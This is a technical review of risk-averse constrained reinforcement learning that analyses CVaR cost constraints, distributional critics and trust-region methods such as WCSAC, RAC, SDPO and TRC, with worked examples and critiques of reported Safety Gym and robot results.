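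The algorithm uses all pairs because a quantile of the future cost is not the average of the quantiles at the possible next states. In the example where the remaining cost is 0 or 100, averaging over next states would give 10 at every quantile level and erase the tail. The algorithm instead treats each prediction at a random level as a random draw from the future cost, and the quantile loss compares the current estimate with many of these draws, from many transitions.

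Dabney and colleagues found on six Atari games that sampling more levels sped up early learning, and that eight of each were enough for most of the long-term benefit. Those experiments used reward, so a bad outcome was a low return.

### CVaR from sampled levels

To estimate CVaR for a state and an action, WCSAC-IQN draws K levels τ̃_k uniformly between 1 − α and 1 and averages the network's outputs:

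CVaR_α(s,a) ≈ (1/K) × Σ Z_τ̃_k(s,a)

At α = 0.1, the method might draw the quantile levels 0.91, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.99. At α = 1, it draws from the whole range, 0 to 1, so the result estimates the mean. Because the formula averages quantiles, it also handles cost distributions with jumps. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) gives the range as α to 1 in the pseudocode but as 1 − α to 1 in the text. The pseudocode is probably a misprint, because at α = 1 that range would contain only the highest quantile.

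Only the CVaR estimate uses the restricted range. The critic still trains on levels from 0 to 1 because its targets must represent the entire future cost, so only about a tenth of the training levels fall in the worst tenth, the part that matters at α = 0.1.

### The two spy games

Yang and colleagues built two small games to compare the critics on costs whose distribution has a known shape. A spy goes on a series of missions. Each mission yields useful information, which is the reward, and leaves traces, which are the cost. For each mission the agent chooses an action a between 0 and 1, with higher values being bolder. The game draws the reward uniformly between −0.25 + a and 0.75 + a + 0.5a², and the cost uniformly between 0.5a and 1.5a.

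In the unimodal game, every spy completes 100 missions and the budget is 25. The episode cost is a sum of 100 random amounts, so it is close to Gaussian if the agent chooses its actions the same way throughout. The bimodal game has a budget of 15, and the episode ends after five missions unless the average reward so far exceeds 0.15. Spies who miss this threshold retire with a low total cost, while the others continue and accumulate much more, so the costs form two peaks.

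An agent that considers only the mean can gain by gambling, because the average reward of a mission, 0.25 + a + 0.25a², grows faster with a than its average cost, which is a. If we treat the total cost in the unimodal game as Gaussian, we can compare the highest expected return within the budget of 25 for a policy that always uses the same action and for one that randomly chooses a = 1 for some missions and a = 0 for the rest.

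| Policy | Mean cost within budget (α = 1) | CVaR at 0.1 within budget |
|---|---|---|
| The same action on every mission | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| a = 1 at random, otherwise a = 0 | 56.3 | 47.4 |

The gambling policy earns more than the steady policy under the mean constraint, where it takes the bold action on 25% of missions. The tail constraint limits it to about 18%, and the steady policy then earns more. The game therefore tests whether an algorithm can recognise and reduce risk, even though the game's costs are nearly Gaussian.

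Yang and colleagues trained both versions of WCSAC for 30,000 steps, using networks with two layers of 16 units, and ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes. At α = 1, the two critics gave very similar results in both games, with mean costs close to the budget. At α = 0.1 in the unimodal game, both kept the CVaR within the budget, and the quantile critic came closer to the limit. Both policies became more cautious than necessary as α fell, especially the Gaussian one.

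In the bimodal game, across five training runs at each level of α, the Gaussian critic met its constraint for α between 0.7 and 1. At lower levels it exceeded the budget, and the excess grew as α fell. The values plotted in Yang's thesis stay below about 19, so the excess over the budget of 15 was at most about 4. The quantile critic met its constraint at every level, but it became more pessimistic as α fell, so the CVaR ended further below the budget and the agent earned less reward than the constraint allowed. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression may estimate the mean more accurately than the shape of the distribution.

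They explain the Gaussian critic's failure by saying that a Gaussian can underestimate the CVaR of a distribution with two peaks. It can, but in this game it should overestimate the CVaR. A spy fails the check with a probability of 22.5% at a = 0, and any bolder action makes failure less likely, so the low-cost peak is always the smaller one. Suppose that a tenth of spies retire early with a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 15. The mean is 13.6 and the standard deviation 4.2, so the Gaussian CVaR at 0.1 is about 21, although the true value is 15. For two narrow peaks like these, the formula underestimates the CVaR at 0.1 only if more than three quarters of the spies retire early, which cannot happen here.

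A Gaussian critic with an accurate mean and variance should therefore have been too cautious in the bimodal game. The breach more likely came from errors in the estimates, perhaps caused by the variance loss, which is biased towards small values, or from the way the algorithm applies the constraint to states in the replay buffer. The unimodal game also suggests estimation errors, because the Gaussian critic missed its target by more than the quantile critic did, even though the costs were almost Gaussian. The spy games are good evidence that WCSAC works better with the quantile critic, but they don't establish that the Gaussian critic did worse because of the shape it assumes.

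### Safety Gym

The same paper compares the critics on three Safety Gym tasks. The first is StaticEnv, again with a budget of 8. In PointGoal, a simple robot has to reach a goal among several hazards and a fragile vase. In CarButton, a car-like robot has to press the correct button while avoiding hazards, wrong buttons and moving objects. The last two tasks have a budget of 25, and the robot navigates with a sensor that measures distances to objects. Every step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and the budgets apply to the undiscounted episode cost.

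Yang and colleagues trained each algorithm with ten random seeds, for 1.5 million steps in StaticEnv and 4.5 million in the other tasks, and ran 100 test episodes per seed. They tested both critics at α = 1 and α = 0.5. The Gaussian version at α = 1 serves as the SAC-Lagrangian baseline. The other baselines were SAC without a constraint, CPO, and PPO-Lagrangian, an on-policy mean-cost method that adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization.

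| Policy | PointGoal return | PointGoal mean cost | PointGoal CVaR at 0.5 | CarButton return | CarButton mean cost | CarButton CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 28.85 | 62.77 | 71.59 | 21.36 | 201.06 | 247.13 |
| CPO | 21.48 | 42.99 | 50.39 | 3.62 | 80.16 | 116.31 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.81 | 24.47 | 30.11 | 0.45 | 26.18 | 35.09 |
| SAC-Lagrangian (Gaussian, α = 1) | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 | 11.45 | 65.03 | 80.86 |
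| Quantile, α = 1 | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |

The quantile critic is the only one that met its own constraint in all three tasks, at both levels of α. In StaticEnv, it had a mean cost of 7.83 and a return of 0.46 at α = 1. At α = 0.5, it had a CVaR of 7.18 and a return of 0.40. SAC-Lagrangian was very slightly over the budget in StaticEnv but had a higher return of 0.75. PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 6.31 but a return of −0.76.

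The CVaR figures need some caution. Yang and colleagues describe them as the average cost of the 500 costliest episodes out of 1,000. If so, plain SAC in StaticEnv, with a mean of 18.53 and a CVaR at 0.5 of 19.11, averaged 17.95 in its 500 cheapest episodes, almost the same as in the costliest. In the 2021 experiment on what appears to be the same task, the averages were about 0.6 for the cheapest half and 42.8 for the costliest. Ranking averages over several episodes, rather than single episodes, would explain the later figures and would hide much of the tail, but nothing in the published description suggests this was done. The same doubt applies to the 46% reduction in CVaR that the Gaussian critic achieved in StaticEnv. The mean costs are unaffected, and they are enough to separate the effect of the critic from that of the tail constraint.

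Most of the improvement in mean cost came from changing the type of critic. At α = 1, where neither the quantile critic nor the Gaussian critic constrains the tail, replacing SAC-Lagrangian's mean-cost critic with the quantile critic reduced the mean cost from 40.39 to 23.41 in PointGoal and from 65.03 to 24.02 in CarButton. Lowering α to 0.5 reduced the mean cost by a further 2.6 in PointGoal and 8.1 in CarButton with the quantile critic, and by 3.2 and 6.5 with the Gaussian critic.

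SAC-Lagrangian did so badly because its multiplier, λ, quickly settled at a small value while the robot was still far over the budget. This happened in PointGoal and CarButton with both versions of the Gaussian critic. Yang and colleagues infer that the critic's estimate had converged to a value below the budget, so the algorithm treated an unsafe policy as safe. In their conclusion they add that the multiplier was not updated fast enough, but a wrong estimate looks like a more likely cause than slow updates, because λ settled so quickly. At α = 1 the Gaussian formula cannot explain the failure, because the constraint uses only the mean.

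It is less clear why the quantile critic estimates the mean better. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and prevents overfitting, but they tested neither idea. The two critics also differ in network design, loss function and the number of errors they learn from per transition. Yang and colleagues report that a gradient step takes about twice as long with the quantile critic. To find out what matters, one could train a quantile network with the same design and use only its mean, or train a mean-cost critic with a Huber loss and comparable computation.

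Changing how the multiplier is updated might have helped as much as changing the critic. The SAC-Lagrangian baseline in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* updates λ from the costs of completed episodes. With a mean episode cost of 40 and a budget of 25, that rule would have kept raising λ whatever the critic predicted. This would not have guaranteed a good policy, because the actor would still have relied on the critic to identify high-cost actions, but the algorithm would not have treated the budget as met.

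PPO-Lagrangian's results also show that a mean constraint doesn't need a quantile critic. In PointGoal it stayed within the mean budget and earned a return of 17.81, compared with 15.46 for the quantile critic at α = 1. In CarButton, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget by about 5%. The quantile critic at α = 1 met the budget there, but its return of 1.40 was about 7% of unconstrained SAC's, so its policy was safe mainly because it accomplished very little.

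Comparing the two versions of the quantile critic shows the effect of the tail constraint. In PointGoal, changing α from 1 to 0.5 lowered the reported CVaR at 0.5 from 28.74 to 22.60, within the budget of 25, and reduced the return by 40%. A tighter mean budget might have done the same. If the shape of the cost distribution stayed the same, lowering the mean to about 20.4 would bring that CVaR down to 25, and the policy trained at α = 0.5 had a similar mean of 20.80. Yang and colleagues did not test a tighter mean budget. They also reported no CVaR at 0.1 for any of the Safety Gym policies, so their results cannot show whether the quantile critic made any of them tail-safe.

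## Why a tail estimate at each state is not the tail of the episode

A tail-safe policy keeps the tail of its episode cost within the budget, but a distributional critic estimates the tail of a different quantity. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- The CVaR of the cost return Z(s,a), which is the tail of the discounted cost that follows one action in one state. The critic learns this.
- The CVaR of the discounted cost of a whole episode, counted from its first step. This includes the randomness in the starting state, which Z(s,a) leaves out because the state is given.
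- The CVaR of the undiscounted episode cost C. This decides whether a policy is tail-safe.

Tetteh and Fleming describe the quantities used in training and evaluation as related but not interchangeable. A policy can satisfy a limit on one and badly violate a limit on another, even if the critic's estimates are perfect.

### What discounting does to the budget

WCSAC's budget conversion (from 15 to 1.5 for 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99) takes no account of when cost arrives, but the discounted cost depends heavily on timing. Suppose a robot gets stuck in a hazard for 100 steps in a row, at a cost of 1 per step. Its episode cost is 100 whenever this happens. If it gets stuck at the very start, the discounted cost from the first step is

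(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 63

If the agent gets stuck for the last 100 steps instead of the first 100, the discounted cost from the first step is multiplied by 0.99⁹⁰⁰, which reduces it to about 0.01. A limit of 1.5 on the discounted cost at the first step would allow this episode, although its total cost is more than six times the budget. The same limit would reject an episode whose only costs are two violations in the first two steps.

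Yang and colleagues note that robots often incur no cost early in an episode. Even a short delay greatly reduces the discounted cost at the start. If the first 100 steps are free and the cost is spread evenly over the other 900, an episode cost of 15 has a discounted value of only 0.61 at the start. The episode cost would have to reach about 37 for the discounted cost to reach 1.5. Long delays may be uncommon, at least in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming recorded 40 episodes of one policy per task, and the costliest navigation episodes accumulated their violations over substantial parts of the episode.

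WCSAC adjusts its multiplier using the average estimate over states from the replay buffer, not just the estimate at the first step. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes the conversion approximately correct, and the arithmetic supports this for the mean. A cost contributes to the cost return of every earlier state in the episode, with weights 1, 0.99, 0.99², …, which add up to nearly 100 unless the cost comes early. Averaged over 1,000 states, each unit of cost therefore counts for about 0.1, which matches the conversion of the budget. In this average, the late accident counts for 10 and the early one for 3.7, both well above 1.5. So at α = 1, if the buffer mostly holds states that the current policy would visit, WCSAC's test is close to comparing the mean episode cost with the original budget.

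### Averaging the tails of different states

The same averaging doesn't work for the tail. Suppose every episode has a new layout of hazards, which the robot can see. The policy incurs no cost in nine layouts out of ten, and in the tenth it always incurs a total cost of 100, spread evenly over the episode.

Once the layout is known, the cost is certain, so the CVaR in each state equals the mean at every α. This CVaR is zero in the easy layouts and about 10 for most of an episode in the hard one, more than six times the limit of 1.5. The average over all states is about 0.9, which is below the limit, so WCSAC lowers the multiplier whether α is 0.1 or 1. Yet the CVaR of the episode cost at α = 0.1 is 100, against a budget of 15.

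Something similar happens when the uncertainty is resolved partway through an episode. Before a robot reaches a dangerous passage, its cost return may have a long tail. Once it has either got through or got stuck, most of the spread in its remaining cost is gone. The batch contains states from both periods, and the later ones contribute tail estimates only slightly above their mean cost return.

WCSAC's formal definition of a safe policy would catch the hard layout, because it requires the CVaR to stay within the budget at every step. But this definition can be too strict by the standard of the episode tail. If the hard layout came up once in 100 episodes, the CVaR at 0.1 of the episode cost would be 10, and the policy would be tail-safe. It would still fail the definition, because the states in that layout would have a cost return of about 10.

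Yang and colleagues defend using replayed states by treating each one as a possible starting state. They add that the mismatch between the buffer and the current policy shrinks during training. These are reasonable arguments for constraining many states, but they don't justify letting a low tail in one state offset a high tail in another.

### Choosing actions by their tails

The actor's penalty has a separate problem that changing the multiplier cannot solve. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proves that choosing the action with the best CVaR in each state can fail to optimise either of the two usual definitions of CVaR for a sequence of decisions.

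Tail safety is a static criterion, which means it concerns the total cost over the whole episode. Static CVaR is the CVaR of that total. Nested CVaR, also called dynamic CVaR, is computed backwards from the end of the episode by applying CVaR at every step to the immediate cost plus the nested CVaR of the next state. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with a cost of 1 with probability 0.5 and no cost otherwise. The static CVaR at 0.5 is about 6.2. The nested CVaR at 0.5 is 10, because it is computed from the worse half of outcomes at every step, although only one episode in 1,024 reaches that total. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calls this compounding a drawback of nested risk, while Lim and Malik point out that nested CVaR can also be too optimistic. According to *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient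 Algorithms* (2024), nested CVaR has the advantage of satisfying a Bellman equation, whereas static risk is easier to interpret.

Lim and Malik's counterexamples use rewards, but the same structure works with costs. Suppose 80% of episodes end immediately with no cost, and in the other 20% the robot reaches a junction. There it can take a detour, which always costs 95, or a shortcut, which costs 100 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. There is no discounting.

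| Action at the junction | CVaR at 0.1 from the junction | CVaR at 0.1 of the episode | Mean episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 95 | 95 | 19 |
| Shortcut | 100 | 40 | 4 |

An algorithm that compares tails at the junction chooses the detour, which more than doubles the tail of the episode. It uses the wrong α because only a fifth of episodes reach the junction, so the worst tenth of all episodes is half of those that do. The correct α at the junction is therefore 0.5, where the shortcut's CVaR is 40.

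Nested CVaR also favours the detour here, but a small change to the example makes it lead to a different choice from the state-by-state rule. Suppose the robot chooses at the start between a certain cost of 95 and a gamble that leads with probability 0.2 to the junction, where only the shortcut is open. The gamble's total cost has a CVaR at 0.1 of 40, so the gamble is better under the state-by-state rule. Its nested CVaR is 100, so the certain cost is better under the nested criterion.

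WCSAC's actor weighs λ times the CVaR against the reward rather than simply choosing the action with the lowest CVaR, but its penalty ranks the actions in the same way. With a budget of 50, only the shortcut is tail-safe. The penalty at the junction is 100λ for the shortcut and 95λ for the detour, so raising λ pushes the actor harder towards the detour, even if λ is updated from observed episode costs, as in some later methods. A mean-cost critic would estimate 20 for the shortcut and 95 for the detour, and so would favour the shortcut, which has the safer tail in this example.

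### When the best action depends on past cost

Rockafellar and Uryasev's work on CVaR provides another way to calculate it:

CVaR_α(C) = the smallest value, over all thresholds s, of s + E[max(C − s, 0)]/α

The best threshold s is the quantile of the episode cost at level 1 − α. For a fixed s, minimising CVaR means minimising the expected amount by which the episode cost exceeds s, which depends on the cost the agent has already incurred.

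Suppose s is 25 and a robot has one decision left. The steady action costs 5. The gamble costs 20 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise.

| Cost so far | Expected excess, steady action | Expected excess, gamble | Lower tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Equal |
| 15 | 0 | 2 | Steady action |
| 25 | 5 | 4 | Gamble |

With no cost so far, neither action can push the total above 25, so the robot can take whichever earns more reward. When the cost so far is 15, the gamble could push the total above 25. When it is 25, every further unit of cost adds to the excess, so the gamble is better because its mean cost is lower. If the robot's observations don't include its past cost, the critic's estimates are the same in all three cases. The CVaR at 0.1 is 5 for the steady action and 20 for the gamble, so the penalty is always lower for the steady action.

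A plan that minimises the CVaR of the whole episode (static CVaR) can look wrong to an agent that recalculates CVaR halfway through from its current state alone. Researchers call this time inconsistency. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that most policy gradient methods for CVaR search only among policies that depend on the current state alone, which are insufficient for static CVaR.

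### Keeping track of the threshold

The standard remedy is to make the past part of the state. Lim and Malik describe a method by Bäuerle and Ott (2011) that carries the threshold along. With costs, the update after each step is

s ← (s − c)/γ

so s is always the cost the agent can still incur before it exceeds the original threshold, expressed on the scale of the current step. A policy that observes both its surroundings and s has all the information it needs. For a given starting threshold, the algorithm finds the policy with the smallest expected excess. It then resets the starting threshold to the relevant quantile of that policy's cost, and repeats. Lim and Malik warn that learning this directly from experience can be slow, because the agent may have to see the same transition under many different thresholds.

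They save much of this effort by using the distribution the critic has already learned. An algorithm can calculate the expected excess over any threshold from the distribution's quantiles and choose the action that minimizes it. If the robot intends to take the shortcut, 96% of episodes have no cost, so the 0.9 quantile is zero and the threshold starts at zero. At the junction, the expected excess is 20 for the shortcut and 95 for the detour, so the robot keeps to the shortcut.

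This method has a gap in its theory. It stores one distribution for each state and action, but later actions depend on the threshold, so the future cost may too. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that Lim and Malik focus on the special case where some optimal policy needs only the original state. Even in that case, they leave open whether the method converges in general. They also mention the practical difficulty that thresholds in the replay buffer may be out of date once the policy has changed.

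Lim and Malik's experiments all use rewards, so the tail is the worst share of returns. In one task the agent makes three decisions in a row, each between a riskier reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The best fixed choice is the riskier reward every time when α is above about 0.63. But for the last decision alone, the safer reward has the higher CVaR whenever α is below about 0.83. Between those levels, an agent that chooses by the CVaR at each state is too cautious at the end. Lim and Malik's method did better than this approach at every level they tested. It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, with the largest gains at low α.

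Lim and Malik trained agents on the Atari game Asterix to maximize CVaR at 0.25, the mean of the worst quarter of returns, using three random seeds. Choosing actions by the CVaR at each state gave both a lower mean return and a worse CVaR at 0.25 than ignoring risk. They caution that longer training might change the outcome.

A simpler version for constrained problems adds the unspent share of the budget to the state. Tetteh and Fleming tried this in the navigation task PointGoal1 and replaced the reward with a penalty once the budget ran out. They tested four combinations of budget and penalty, with one training run each. As the penalty grew, return fell towards zero but the policy did not become tail-safe, which was also the result with the other constraints they tried. A policy that knows the past cost can respond to it, but training may not find a good response.

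### The quantile level of past cost

RAC, the algorithm in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), instead gives the policy the quantile level of the agent's cost so far. (This is a different group from the one that developed WCSAC.) A level of 0.9 means that the agent has reached its current state with a higher cost than in about 90% of the other cases where the policy gets there. RAC uses undiscounted cost over a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't need to convert the budget.

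The motivating example is a ten-step problem with a budget of 15, small enough to solve by trying all the options. The table gives the highest expected return within the budget.

| Constraint | Policy with the state only | Policy with the quantile level too |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost (α = 1) | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 9.40 | 13.93 |

Giving the policy the cost so far makes no difference to return under a mean constraint, but raises it by 48% under the strictest tail constraint. Giving it only the number of remaining steps instead might achieve some of this gain, but the comparison doesn't test that.

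To find the quantile level, RAC needs the distribution of the cost before each state. It learns this with a second distributional critic that runs backwards in time. Write B(sₜ,aₜ) for the random cost accumulated up to and including step t. Then

B(sₜ,aₜ) = cₜ + B(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)

where the two sides have the same distribution. The algorithm trains this critic with the quantile Huber loss, like an ordinary quantile critic, but takes its targets from the previous step instead of the next one.

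An ordinary quantile network turns a level into a cost, while RAC has to turn a known cost into a level. Yang, Jin and colleagues therefore restrict the critic to functions that a formula can invert, and call it an invertible backward distributional critic. The version they use in Safety Gym predicts the cost at level τ as

wA cos(πτ) + (1 − w)B₀

where networks supply A, B₀ and the weight w for each state and action. Given an accumulated cost C, the level is then

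τ = (1/π) arccos[(C − (1 − w)B₀)/(wA)]

For a given state and action, this formula and the simpler linear version can only describe symmetric distributions. If 90% of episodes reach a state with no cost and 10% reach it with a cost of 100, neither version can represent that. The policy may still work, because the calculated level changes steadily with the past cost even when its value is wrong. The constraint is more vulnerable to this error, because RAC uses the level in a bound on the total cost.

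This bound combines the past with the future. If the past cost is at level ν, then for any τ up to ν

quantile of the total at τ ≤ past cost + quantile of the future cost at 1 − ν + τ

For example, when ν = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, the past and future costs each stay at or below their own 0.95 quantile with probability 0.95. Both do so together with probability at least 0.9, however the two costs are related. The bound is therefore safe, but it can be very conservative. At ν = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, the future term becomes the highest possible future cost.

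RAC turns this bound into a constraint at each state but uses a single multiplier for all states, which it updates from the average violation over a batch. States within their limits can therefore offset states that exceed theirs, as in WCSAC. RAC does avoid old states, because it empties its buffer after every update.

Yang, Jin and colleagues compared RAC with WCSAC on two Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 25, using 100 test episodes. They measured each policy's CVaR at the level used to train it.

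| Policy | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 CVaR | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 6.0 | 39.4 | 14.0 | 27.6 |
| RAC, α = 0.9 | 2.0 | 15.9 | −5.2 | 8.7 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 2.3 | 32.0 | 7.0 | 42.8 |
| RAC, α = 0.5 | −3.1 | 16.3 | −22.5 | 12.3 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 4.1 | 25.0 | 5.1 | 46.2 |
| RAC, α = 0.1 | −3.7 | 20.0 | −28.8 | 13.0 |

RAC met every constraint, while WCSAC violated all but one. But five of RAC's six returns are negative. The reward measures progress towards the goal, so a negative return suggests that the robot mostly moved away from the goal. RAC also left much of its budget unused, which is consistent with its conservative bound. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quantile level, because RAC and WCSAC also differ in their underlying algorithm and constraint.

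The remaining tests required every episode to stay within its limit. In a simulated drone task, neither RAC nor PPO-Lagrangian had any violations, and RAC had the best return of the constrained methods, at −28.3 compared with −29.9 for PPO-Lagrangian. In a simulation that assigns jobs to servers under a spending limit, RAC exceeded the limit in 11.8% of cases and PPO-Lagrangian in 46.2%, but RAC's return was about 14% worse.

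## Trust-region methods for one and several tail constraints

WCSAC and RAC both enforce their constraints with a multiplier that rises only after the estimated cost exceeds the limit. If the early policies are very unsafe, the multiplier can rise so far that the agent hardly moves afterwards. Trust-region methods avoid these problems by predicting the reward and cost of slightly different policies before each update. They then choose the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. The predictions use data from existing policies, so they are reliable only for policies close to those. The algorithm therefore limits how far each update can move the policy.

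CPO constrains a policy's mean cost by predicting it before the policy runs. To constrain the tail, an algorithm has to predict the policy's CVaR instead.

### A barrier in place of the multiplier

Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser version of the idea that allows many kinds of constraint. Each constraint has the form ρ(Y) ≤ d, where Y is an accumulated cost or reward and ρ is any function with a gradient or subgradient, such as the mean, CVaR, variance or probability of failure. The probability of failure is the mean of a cost that is 1 if the episode ends in a bad state and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, SDPO, learns the distribution of Y with an implicit quantile network and calculates ρ from sampled quantiles. For a measure such as CVaR, it connects the actor to the critic and differentiates through both networks to update the actor.

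SDPO restrains its steps in the same way as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive to change the probability of an action by more than a set percentage per update. The constraint enters the objective as a logarithmic barrier:

PPO objective + ln(d − ρ(Y))/η

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the risk approaches its limit. Its gradient penalizes each extra unit of risk by 1/(η(d − ρ)). With d = 25 and η = 20, the penalty is 0.0025 when the risk is 5 and 0.05 when it is 24. The barrier acts like a multiplier that responds immediately to changes in risk. But the logarithm is undefined above the limit, so SDPO has to start from a safe policy, such as standing still.

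Zhang and Weng prove that the barrier reduces the PPO objective by at most 1/η per constraint if the algorithm solves the barrier problem exactly and the solution meets some further conditions. The theorem limits the loss of reward, but because it assumes that the solution satisfies the constraints, it does not limit violations by a policy trained on estimates.

For CVaR, SDPO averages the CVaRs from different starting states. Zhang and Weng call this cautious because the result is at least as high as the CVaR of the average cost over starting states. But it can be lower than the CVaR of the episode cost, because each episode starts in only one state. In the earlier example with ten layouts, the average of the CVaRs is 10, while the CVaR of the episode cost at level 0.1 is 100.

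Their CVaR tests all use reward, so the worst share is the lowest returns. In random decision problems with 1,000 states and ten actions, SDPO had to keep CVaR at α = 0.1 above 51 or, in separate runs, variance below 2. Over ten runs, it met each limit faster than Lagrangian baselines. With 2019 stock prices and a CVaR floor of zero, SDPO ended with more profit than unconstrained PPO at all three levels of α, again over ten runs.

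In Safety Gym, Zhang and Weng constrained only the mean cost and, in one variant, the probability of entering a hazard. Over ten runs in PointGoal1, SDPO stayed within the cost budget of 25, while CPO exceeded it. In every Safety Gym task, SDPO learned faster or reached a higher return than IPO, the mean-cost barrier method it extends. This resembles WCSAC's result at α = 1, where a quantile critic helped under a mean-cost constraint.

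### Predicting the CVaR of a nearby policy

Kim and Oh (2023), in *TRC*, apply a CVaR constraint to a separate cost within the framework of CPO. Write J_C(π) for the expected discounted cost of an episode under the current policy π. CPO predicts the cost of a new policy π′ as

J_C(π′) ≈ J_C(π) + E[(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) × A_C(s,a)]/(1 − γ)

where A_C(s,a), the cost advantage, is the amount by which action a costs more than the current policy's average in state s. The ratio gives more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often. All the data come from the current policy.

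CVaR has no such formula, so Kim and Oh assume that the discounted cost of an episode is Gaussian and use WCSAC's formula for its CVaR. This needs only the mean and the variance. They predict the mean square J_S, the expected square of the discounted cost, with a second formula of the same kind, and combine the two:

predicted CVaR = J_C(π′) + k√(J_S(π′) − J_C(π′)²)

At α = 0.125, the level used in the experiments, k is 1.65. TRC maximises the predicted reward while keeping the predicted CVaR within the budget and limiting the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. If no policy within the KL limit can meet the budget, TRC leaves reward out of the update and only reduces the predicted CVaR.

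J_C and J_S are both averages over all starting states, so TRC's estimate includes the differences between starting states. In the example with ten layouts, the discounted cost from the first step is about 10 in the hard layout and zero in the others. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the Gaussian CVaR at 0.1 is 6.3. The true CVaR is 10, but both values are far above the discounted limit of 1.5, whereas WCSAC's average over states was below it. TRC still discounts from the first step, so violations late in a long episode hardly count.

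TRC trains a separate network to estimate the mean square. Its loss compares square roots, so it has the same downward bias as WCSAC's variance loss. For the action that leads to a remaining cost of 100 with probability 0.1, the target is 9,801 in a tenth of samples and zero in the rest, so the correct mean square is about 980. The loss is smallest at about 98, which is the square of the mean cost of 9.9 and therefore implies a variance of zero.

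### What the bound guarantees

Kim and Oh prove that the Gaussian CVaR of the new policy is at most the predicted value plus a constant times D, the largest difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities in any state. This bound holds for any cost distribution, but the quantity it bounds, the mean plus k standard deviations, equals the CVaR only if the cost is Gaussian.

The algorithm then drops the term with D because, as Kim and Oh explain, it would make the steps too small. One part of the term is 2γεD/(1 − γ)², where ε is the most that one action from the new policy adds to the expected cost in any state. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and D = 0.02, this part is about 4, while the whole discounted budget in their experiments is 2.5. Without the term, TRC's prediction may be too low. The limit on the KL divergence keeps the error small but gives no useful bound on it.

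### TRC's results in simulation and on a robot

Kim and Oh trained TRC on Safety Gym's goal task with three robots and five random seeds. They ran the mean-cost baselines with limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 per step and reported the best result, so a tighter limit could compensate for constraining only the mean. TRC and the other CVaR methods used a limit of 0.025. The score in the table is the total reward divided by one plus the number of violations, where a violation is a step inside a hazard.

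| Method | Point score | Point violation rate: mean (CVaR) | Car score | Car violation rate: mean (CVaR) | Doggo score | Doggo violation rate: mean (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9 | 0.003 (0.017) | 15.6 | 0.002 (0.016) | 11.1 | 0.004 (0.019) |
| CPO | 8.3 | 0.020 (0.058) | 12.9 | 0.011 (0.041) | 6.0 | 0.021 (0.056) |
| WCSAC | −0.2 | 0.016 (0.167) | 5.6 | 0.003 (0.067) | 10.5 | 0.001 (0.009) |

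The CVaR values come from applying the Gaussian formula to the mean and variance of the violation counts, not from averaging the worst episodes. The conclusion about TRC still mostly holds, because a cost that is never negative cannot have a CVaR above its mean divided by α. This bound is about 0.024 for the point robot and 0.016 for the car, both below 0.025. For the four-legged doggo robot it is 0.032, so the true CVaR could exceed 0.025.

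On the point task, Kim and Oh also plotted the baselines at all three limits, and TRC had the best combination of high reward and few violations during training. This is better evidence than a comparison at a single limit, although TRC and CPO may differ in more than the constraint.

The policies were also tested on a real Clearpath Jackal wheeled robot without further training. Each method ran for ten episodes. TRC hit no obstacles, while CPO hit one in four of its ten episodes. WCSAC also hit none, but its reward was negative. Ten episodes are too few to measure a rare failure. Even a policy that crashes in a quarter of episodes would have about a 6% chance of completing all ten safely.

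### Reusing old data

TRC learns only from data that the current policy collected, so it learns slowly on complex robots. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023) adds a replay buffer. The algorithm estimates the current mean and mean square from fresh data, and uses old data only to predict how a policy change would alter them. The ratio in the prediction becomes π′(a|s)/μ(a|s), where μ is the policy that collected the data.

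The error bound now contains the product of the new policy's distances from μ and from the current policy. Old data can therefore be useful if the step is small enough. The algorithm adapts its step to the age of the data. With a basic KL limit of 0.001, an update can use the full limit if the current policy matches μ. If the divergence between μ and the current policy is 0.01, the limit falls to about 0.00008.

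This version still assumes Gaussian costs and drops the error term before optimising. A doubtful step in the proof replaces a sum of two standard deviations in a denominator with the CVaR, which is valid only if the sum is at least as large as the CVaR. If both standard deviations are 0.5 and the mean is 2, the sum is 1 and the CVaR at 0.125 is 2.8, so the printed bound may be too low. The networks now minimise ordinary squared error, a clear improvement because it removes the bias in the mean square.

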